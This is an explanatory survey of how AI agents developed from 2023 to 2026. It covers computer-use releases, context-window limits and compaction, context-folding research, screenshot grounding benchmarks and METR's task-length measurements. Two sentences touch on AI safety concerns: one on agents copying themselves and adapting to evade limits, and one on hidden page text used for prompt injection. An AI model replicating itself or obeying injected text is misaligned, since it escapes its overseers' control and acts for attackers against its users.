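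Anthropic moved faster in October 2024, releasing computer use without first holding a long trial among selected users. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that Claude could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic labelled the feature a public beta and offered it that day only to developers using its API or two cloud services.

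Anthropic said it released computer use early to get feedback from developers. It called the feature experimental and error-prone, said that scrolling, dragging and zooming were still difficult, and advised starting with low-risk tasks. Because of the risk of spam, misinformation and fraud, it had also built classifiers, programs that detect when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide the computer themselves. They therefore decided which files and accounts Claude could reach.

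On OSWorld, Claude scored 14.9% using only screenshots, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. Claude's score rose to 22.0% when it was allowed more steps. Anthropic reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested the new model before release, and that its own tests for catastrophic risks had shown no need for stricter safeguards. The announcement gave no results from either set of tests, so outsiders could not use it to judge how dangerous the feature was. Anthropic also named six companies that were trying computer use on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps, but did not report how often those tasks succeeded.

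### How soon people expected agents to do long work

Chatterjee wrote that expectations had exceeded results since AutoGPT, which bloggers and investors declared to be the future. *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 essay, expressed great uncertainty about how far or how fast such agents could progress, but argued that it was a mistake to judge them only by what they could do at the time. Kinniment and colleagues wanted researchers to forecast agents' ability to copy themselves and adapt, because a system might be much harder to limit once it had that ability.

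In April 2024 Xie and colleagues concluded that models were still far from serving as computer assistants. Six months later Anthropic expected computer use to improve rapidly "in the coming months", but did not say when agents would be able to complete work lasting hours or days.

Existing tests gave little basis for such a date. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, completed some of the substeps of self-replication tasks but succeeded in none of 100 trials. An agent can improve at every part of a long job while its score for the whole job stays at zero. Most tasks in WebArena and OSWorld, by contrast, were so short that even a perfect score would not have shown whether an agent could do a day's work.

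## Context limits and how agents work around them, 2023 to 2026

An agent that works all day produces far more text than fits in its model's context window. By late 2026, leading models had windows of about a million tokens, roughly 120 times the size of GPT-4's standard window in 2023, but long jobs still exceeded those windows.

### Why windows have limits

Most language models are transformers, which use a process called attention to compare each token with every earlier one and work out which of them matter. A text of *n* tokens contains about *n*²/2 pairs, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. There are about 20 billion pairs in 200,000 tokens and 500 billion in a million, and a large model goes through them in each of its dozens of layers.

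The server stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole record again for every new token. The stored data, called the KV cache, grows in proportion to the text. If a model has 64 layers and each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value, one token takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes. For a single run, a record of 200,000 tokens then takes 52 gigabytes, and a record of a million takes 262 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor.

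Longer contexts also cost customers more. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the software directory TrustList's entry on the model OpenAI released in November 2026, input costs $8 per million tokens, or $0.40 per million if the server has already cached it. Both rates double for requests of more than 272,000 tokens. Rereading a cached record of 100,000 tokens therefore costs about 4 cents at each step of an agent's work. At 900,000 tokens, it costs 72 cents per step, or $72 for a hundred steps, before any output.

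Training also limits how well models use long contexts. A model learns to use distant text only from examples in which distant text matters, and few documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers usually train on shorter texts and then extend the window with a smaller amount of long material, so a model may accept a million tokens despite little training on inputs of that length. Long histories also slow agent training. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* that each training step took longer when the agent kept a full history of up to 327,680 tokens than when it worked in a window a tenth of that size.

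### How many steps fit

Suppose a context window holds 200,000 tokens, the system prompt (the standing instructions and tool descriptions) takes 5,000, and each tool result takes 1,500. The remaining 195,000 tokens have room for 130 results. The model's reasoning and commands also take up space. If they add 500 tokens per step, the window has room for only 97 steps.

| Window | Steps, counting only tool results | Steps, counting the model's writing too |
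|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 130 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 663 | 497 |

At 30 seconds a step, the smaller context window would last about 49 minutes and the larger one about four hours. Real results vary a lot in size. The Sphinx bug report and code files in the SWE-bench example were as long as 14 typical results, and screenshots also use tokens.

A model's context window must hold its output as well as its input. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer documentation for the September 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and the other 128,000 are for output. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released nine months before GPT-6 Astra, had a window of 400,000 tokens, as Harvey (2025) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

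Anthropic's models have similar limits. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a million-token window and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for the model, which was released in June 2026. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same figures for the September version. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic advertises that the next version can do engineering work that runs for days, which at the rate assumed above would fill a million-token window many times over.

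The same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text in different models, because models split text into tokens differently. *Claude Context Window*, a guide for developers, calculates that a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who switches from Sonnet to Opus could therefore lose about a quarter of the usable space, even though the advertised window is the same size.

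### How much of the window a model can use

A model can accept a text without being able to use all of it. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a series of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came at the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than with no documents at all.

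Later models became good at finding one distinctive sentence in a long text, so researchers made the search harder. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about a particular animal. The model then has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the sixth poem. Because all the poems share a subject, it cannot find the right one by matching words and must keep track of their order. The score measures how closely its text matches the original. Models from 2026 had clearly different scores on the version with eight such requests.

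| Model | Input tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 million | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The first five scores come from Anthropic, as reported in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, and the last two from OpenAI. OpenAI's tests included inputs half as long as Anthropic's, so a difference of a few points between the two groups means little. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on the longer ones, while Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. Willison thought OpenAI might have solved one of the field's lasting problems.

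That may be true of retrieval, but agents need more. MRCR prompts specify exactly what to look for, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to recognise that something it read 300 steps ago matters to its next action. Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists a score of 81% for the same model on long-context reasoning in *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves more room for improvement.

Tests of agents have shown larger losses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history of interaction, success fell below 10%, even though the information the agents needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the goal or repeated themselves, and less often because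 they couldn't find information. The study is older than most of the models in the table, so today's losses may be smaller. A later section covers experiments that separate the effect of a long history from that of many steps.

Still, a larger window usually helps. Sun and colleagues tested Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of web documents. In one question, the agent must identify a fictional character who occasionally addresses the audience, has a backstory involving ascetics and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes (the answer is Plastic Man). The model answered 28.6% of the questions with a window of 32,768 tokens and 47.8% with a window of 327,680.

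### Compaction

After compaction, an agent continues with its standing instructions, a summary of the older steps and perhaps the most recent steps in full. In the 200,000-token budget above, a summary of 5,000 tokens would leave room for another 95 steps. The agent can compact its record again whenever the window fills, so the window no longer limits how long the job can be.

Compaction loses detail. OpenAI warns in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that no longer knows why a fix failed may try it again. The losses add up because each new summary is made from the previous one instead of the original record. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

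Sun and colleagues measured the benefit of summaries by giving Seed-OSS-36B up to ten windows of 32,768 tokens, with a summary carried from each window to the next. They trained this agent and two others on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent with summaries scored 52.7%, compared with 44.6% for an agent with only one small window and 54.0% for one that kept its full history in the large window. Summaries closed 86% of the gap between the small and large windows. Before this training they had closed only about half of it, which suggests that writing and using summaries is partly a skill models have to learn.

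Developers began training models for context compaction. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap*, lists it among the features of GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI tuned in December 2025 for long programming jobs.

### Notes and search

An agent can also write notes to a file as it works. On a large programming job, these might include the user's requirements, the design decisions so far and the fixes that failed. After a compaction, the agent reads the file back. It writes the notes while the details are still in its context and doesn't have to condense them again at each compaction, so they avoid the repeated loss that affects summaries. However, the notes contain only what the agent thought worth recording, and outdated notes may mislead it.

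Retrieval deals with the first of these problems by keeping the full record outside the window. The agent sends a search query, and a program returns passages that match the query's words or meaning. Five 300-token passages would take up no more room than one typical tool result, however large the stored record. But an agent has to suspect that something exists before it can look for it. A poor search also misses relevant material, as the word-matching search in the first SWE-bench tests often did.

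In Codex, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that its notes omit. At launch, users had to switch on this experimental feature, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The announcement includes no measurement of how much the feature improves results. Anthropic said Fable 5 stayed focused over millions of tokens and used its own notes to improve its work.

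### Handing subtasks to other agents

Delegation spreads a job over several context windows. A lead agent gives a subagent written instructions for a subtask, and the subagent starts with an empty window, does the work and reports back. If the instructions and report for each subtask together take 1,500 tokens, a lead agent with 195,000 free tokens could delegate 130 subtasks. If each subagent filled its own 200,000-token window, the team could take about 12,600 steps.

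Information can get lost in both directions. The subagent knows only what is in its instructions, so it may break a rule that the user gave the lead agent earlier. The lead agent sees only the subagent's report and cannot tell whether it omits something important the subagent noticed. Albayaydh and colleagues found that vague instructions and misunderstandings between agents were common causes of failure, and that coordination overhead often cancelled the benefit of having more agents. Sun and colleagues add that such systems often depend on a division of labour that people designed by hand for one kind of problem.

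By late 2026, AI developers were building delegation into their products. OpenAI offered it to programmers as a beta feature, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

### Context-Folding

Sun and colleagues proposed a method that lies between compaction and delegation. The agent has two extra tools, "branch" and "return". It calls "branch" to start a subtask, such as checking whether a candidate answer fits all the clues. When it finishes the subtask, it calls "return" with a short message about the outcome. The scaffold then deletes the steps in between, leaving only the "branch" call and the returned message.

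An ordinary agent chooses its action at step *i* based on the question and the whole history of actions and results, (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ₋₁). A folding agent instead uses the question and *F*(history), where *F* removes the intermediate steps of every finished branch. For example, if an agent runs one branch from step 2 to step 4 and another from step 5 to step 8, then at step 9 it sees step 1 in full but only the opening call and closing message of each branch.

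A branch begins with everything in the main thread, so the agent does not have to brief it from scratch as it would a subagent, which starts with an empty window. Folding also happens when a subtask ends, whereas compaction may interrupt one halfway because the window is full. Since the text before the branch has not changed, the server can reuse the KV cache from that point instead of processing the main thread again. Folding loses the evidence inside the branch. If the branch returns a message that a candidate failed one condition, the agent can no longer check from the main thread whether it misread the page.

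In one example, the agent had to find a research publication from a set of clues. It explored the subject and picked a candidate, but could not confirm that it matched every clue, so it widened the search and found the right publication. The whole process took 107,000 tokens, but by using four branches, the agent kept the main thread to 6,000.

Seed-OSS-36B did not use the tools well at first. It did too much reading in the main thread, or finished a subtask and started the next one in the same branch. Rewarding it only for correct answers made this worse, and the share of BrowseComp-Plus runs it finished within the limit fell from 81% to 74%. Sun and colleagues then added penalties to the training. Once the main thread filled more than half the window, the model was penalized for everything it wrote there except opening a branch. It received a smaller penalty when another model, GPT-5-nano,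 judged that it had strayed outside a branch's subtask. With these penalties, it finished 94% of its runs.

The table gives the results for Seed-OSS-36B after training. The summary agent and the folding agent could each use up to ten small windows' worth of tokens in total.

| Method | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,768 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
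| Summaries | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, ordinary training | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, training with penalties | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the folding agent beat the summary agent by 9.3 points, but by only 4.0 when both had the same ordinary training. The rest of the lead came from the penalties, and nobody designed equivalent ones for the summary agent. The test also had only 150 questions, so the folding agent's lead over the full-history agent amounts to 12 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over the full-history agent was three tasks out of 500, effectively a tie.

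Matching the agent with the full history is still useful if the folding agent needs only a tenth of the context window. But the folding agent averaged 96.5 tool calls per programming task, compared with 55.4 for the agent with the full history. Some of its success may come from the extra work that folding allowed, rather than from a clearer view of the task.

Sun and colleagues tested longer jobs by joining up to 50 questions into one request. The folding agent's advantage over the full-history agent, which was given a million tokens, grew with the number of questions. At 50 questions, the folding agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, although it had never used more than ten in training. Letting it run several branches at once did not help, perhaps because these questions require following one lead after another. It read 110 web pages per question instead of 80 and scored 61.3%.

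*FoldAct* (2025), a follow-up, explains why such skills are hard to train. Most actions give the agent new information about its task, but a summary replaces the record the agent will use to choose all its later actions. A bad summary may cause a mistake many steps later, and training has to trace that mistake back to a small part of what the model wrote. Training with summaries also takes more computation, because the model may see a different shortened record at each turn and the training software has to process each version separately.

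### How the scaffold changes a score

These methods can affect a test result as much as a change of model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Willison notes that OpenAI's scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The run with OpenAI's scaffold also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the default. Because OpenAI made both changes at once, the result does not show how much compaction contributed.

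According to Chen and colleagues, one of the main unsolved problems in measuring long tasks is how to divide credit between the model and its scaffold. This also matters for staged releases, because a developer or outside tester who evaluates a model in a basic scaffold may underestimate what customers can do with it a month later, when someone has built a scaffold with better memory.

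## Reading screens and images, 2023 to 2026

An agent that fills in forms, edits spreadsheets or tests a website has to identify what is on the screen and where to click. OpenAI held back GPT-4's image input for much of 2023. The first models to attempt whole desktop tasks from screenshots failed nearly all of them. By late 2026 the best models could find most targets even in crowded professional software, but they still misread some pictures that people can read easily.

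### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, so other software must first convert a picture into them. It usually cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. A patch 32 pixels on a side contains 3,072 numbers, for the red, green and blue of each pixel. A neural network called a vision encoder turns these numbers into a list in the same form as a text token and adds the patch's position. The model then processes the image and text tokens together, so attention can connect the word "Save" in a request with the patches that show a Save button.

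Patch sizes vary, and some encoders merge neighbouring patches. At one token per 32-pixel patch, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot takes 2,040 tokens, and a 5,120 by 2,880 pixel screenshot from a large monitor takes 14,400. Suppose an agent has a 200,000-token window, its system prompt takes 5,000 tokens, and each step adds one screenshot and 500 tokens of model output. The remaining 195,000 tokens fit 76 steps with the smaller screenshots but only 13 with the larger ones.

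To save tokens, developers often shrink large images before the model receives them. Shrinking the large screenshot to 1,280 by 720 pixels reduces it to 920 tokens, but merges every 16 pixels into one. Text 12 pixels high ends up 3 pixels high, too small to tell an 8 from a 3, and reasoning about the image afterwards can't restore the lost detail. Shrinking also magnifies click errors, because the scaffold has to multiply the model's coordinates on the small image by four to find the point on the real screen. A 5-pixel error therefore becomes a 20-pixel one.

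### Screenshots or page structure

A scaffold can give the agent text instead of a picture. Every web page has an underlying structure that lists its headings, links, buttons and fields. Operating systems keep a similar list, called the accessibility tree, for other programs. Screen readers use it to describe a program to blind people. An agent might read that element 214 is a button labelled "Save" and reply with a command to click it. The agent doesn't need to work out coordinates or recognise letters in an image.

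This approach depends on how well the program's developers labelled its parts. An icon without a label may appear only as "button", and a map or chart as an empty rectangle. A program on a remote computer may reach the agent only as a picture. The structure of a busy page can also take more tokens than a screenshot, and may include buttons that a user couldn't click because a pop-up covers them. The structure may also contain text that users never see, which attackers can use for prompt injection, as a later section describes.

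Screenshots work with any program that a person can operate by sight. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to move between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so that developers need not build a connection to each one. But a screenshot shows only what is visible at one moment. The agent has to scroll to see the rest of a long page, and the page may change before the agent acts. If an advertisement loads and pushes everything down, a click meant for "Continue" may open the advertisement.

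In the first OSWorld tests, in 2024, the best-scoring agent used a text description of the screen, called the accessibility tree, instead of screenshots. By August 2026, screenshots were enough for most of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results on a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree or the ability to act through code. The best entry on the full board, which includes agents with those aids, scored 90.2%. The two entries are different agents, so the gap doesn't measure how much the aids help.

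### Grounding

An agent that works from screenshots has to turn an instruction such as "press Save" into the right point on the screen, a task called grounding. Some instructions name the target, such as "the new project button". Others describe what it does, such as "switch to weekly view in the calendar", an example from *GUI-Actor* (2025). The second kind can be harder because the button may be an icon with no words to match.

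*SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot, an early grounding benchmark with more than 600 screenshots from phones, computers and websites. Models had more trouble locating icons than text on this benchmark. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) made the task harder by using professional software for programming, design, engineering and science, as well as office programs. Experts wrote its 1,581 tasks for 23 programs. In Quartus II, which engineers use to design circuits, 32 of the 45 targets are icons, according to the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*.

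Each task consists of a screenshot, a short instruction and a box, hidden from the model, around the correct element. The model gives the coordinates of a click and passes if the point falls inside the box (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The largest screenshots are 5,120 by 2,880 pixels, so an icon 24 pixels square would cover one part in 25,600 of the screen.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% |
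| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GUI-Spotlight | 38.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GUI-Spotlight | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

The first three scores come from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which trained small models to narrow their focus in steps instead of choosing a point immediately. This partly makes up for the detail lost in a large screenshot. OpenAI published the other three in September 2026, for models working without tools, such as one that crops and enlarges part of the image. GPT-6 Astra missed about one target in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly one in four.

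The benchmark tests only one click at a time, and the instruction already identifies what to click. A real agent also has to decide which button it needs. A model that can read a label may still fail to locate it precisely. In tests by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 95.9% at transcribing text from images but 75.5% at marking where text was.

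### Misplaced clicks on a long form

Suppose an agent fills in an insurance application that takes 80 clicks, and each click has a 1% chance of landing in the wrong place. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of completing the form without a misplaced click.

Many of these errors are easy to fix. If the agent clicks on empty space, the next screenshot shows that the field is still blank, and the website may reject a form with a missing answer. But if the agent clicks "No" instead of "Yes" on a question about past claims, the form looks complete and the website accepts it. An agent that catches and corrects nine in ten of its misplaced clicks would get about 92% of the forms right. It can catch such errors by reading the selected answers from the page's text structure before submitting, unless a misplaced click lands on "Submit" first.

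### Humanity's First Exam

Models can misread what they are shown even when they don't have to click anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Of these, 316 include an image and the rest are text only. In one of the image questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

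Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 321 questions, each of which at least one of five existing models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variations on each question, changing names, wording or layout but not the skill involved, and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong. Four people attempted each original question without a calculator, web search or AI, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three solved it. They also removed many other questions that they found ambiguous or wrongly marked. This left 136 families of four related questions. People typically took about a minute per question.

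Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. Six correct answers give 1, five give one third and four give one fifteenth. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions in a family, so a single wrong answer out of 24 cuts the family's score from 1 to one third.

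| Model | Single try | Consistent, all families | Consistent, maths and rule-following | Consistent, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

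The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter consistency measure. Given 16 tries, all five got at least one right answer in every family. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the consistency measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points below it on consistency.

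Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An agent could reduce the second kind of error by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but this would not help with the first kind. Asking a different model is also of limited use, because models often failed on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, while the other three questions caused little trouble.

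Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Many wrong answers were close, for instance off by one. Models repeatedly made mistakes with overlapping or partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon attributed 72% to perception when it repeated the classification.

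Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. On average, higher effort raised the models' scores by 28.5 points on following strict instructions and by 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9% on vision. Exceptions included Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gained about 20 points on vision. Extra reasoning probably helped less with images because a model can recheck a calculation by writing out its steps, but in this test it could not zoom in on the picture.

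These scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people could answer correctly 16 times out of 16. Among the original questions, before the researchers removed the ones people found difficult, people did best on vision, the category in which models did worst.

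Other tests point to perception as a weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions designed to be easy for people and hard to answer without looking at the picture, and models consistently did poorly on them. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, more of the models' errors came from misreading the image than from reasoning badly about it.

### What the leading models can take in

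At the end of 2026, the leading models all accept text and images, but only some accept audio or video. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts neither and replies only in text, according to TrustList. Kelly and colleagues' tests show that Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models accept images. Google's Gemini line has accepted audio and video since 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video and can reply in speech, according to WaveSpeed's *Qwen3.5-Omni vs GPT-4o vs Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

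A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can operate a computer, but it receives the screen as a series of screenshots. It may miss an error message that disappears after two seconds, and it cannot tell from one screenshot whether a program is working or has frozen. It is also poorly suited to playing fast games or checking that an animation runs smoothly. Without help from other software, it cannot follow a spoken meeting or detect that a video's sound is out of sync with its picture.

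Developers can work around some of these limits. Speech-recognition software can turn a meeting into text, though the transcript may lose tone of voice and background sounds. Software can also split a video into still images. At one full-HD frame per second and 2,040 tokens per frame, ten minutes of video would take about 1.2 million tokens, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's input limit of 922,000. Shrinking each frame to 920 tokens would make the video fit, but small text might become unreadable, and the images would still leave out anything that happened between frames.

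## Measuring agents by how long the task takes a person, 2025 to 2026

The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 reported the share of tasks an agent completed. A score of 14% on WebArena doesn't show whether the agent can do work that takes a person a minute or an hour. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* proposed rating each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and each agent by the length of task it can complete. Speeding up one Python program with a graphics processor, for example, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR's chart of the results became well known, and one commentator called it "the most important chart in the world". Critics have since questioned almost every step of METR's method.

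### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five long research problems from another called RE-Bench. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

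METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average, two and a half hours, gives more weight to the slow attempt. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the time.

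METR then prepares the agent by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to ability. Next, the agent makes about six to eight independent attempts at each main task, within limits on tokens and time. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The formula for the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

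where *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

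horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4.

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which stops a few large families from dominating the result.

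To estimate the uncertainty in the horizon, METR draws a new random sample from its task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the range containing 95% of the resulting estimates. That range shows how much the horizon might change with a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or a badly chosen curve.

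### A worked example

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the report put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours.

These two figures determine the whole curve. The 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/8. Since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, 1/β is 1.5 and β is 2/3. For a 24-hour task, *t*/*h* is 2, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 2^(2/3)), or about 39%. The same calculation gives the other rows in this table.

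| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

Agents' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points, but reaching 80% reliability instead of 50% requires tasks an eighth as long. If errors were independent, as a simple baseline assumes, tasks about a third as long would be enough.

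METR doesn't report 99% horizons, and the figure in the first row looks implausible for a model that can often do a day's work. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time reliably on people. The result would also depend heavily on faulty tasks and on the curve chosen to fit the data. If one task in a hundred had a broken grader that rejected correct work, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

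The original figures are also rough. According to Metavert, the report's range is 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 80% horizon.

### Task length is not running time

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and they measure its difficulty. People often misread them as the time an agent can work by itself. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents often write a piece of code in one go, where a person would write and revise it, and they have less to look up. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. METR does not publish running times because they vary so much with the scaffold and the company hosting the model.

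An agent can run for a long time without having a long time horizon, as AutoGPT did when it got stuck in unproductive loops. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can do engineering work that runs for days, but this describes running time. To judge its horizon, a customer would still need to know how long the same work would take a person and how often the agent succeeds.

An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, using GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some failures, much as Kelly and colleagues found with their easy questions.

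### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. That is nearly 11 doublings in six years, or one every 6.7 months, close to the seven months that METR estimated from all its models. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises ever faster towards a fixed date), but both fit the data much worse than steady doubling. It did not rely on a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like steady doubling, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

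In January 2026 METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, some because their instructions were confusing or their scoring had errors. This raised the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

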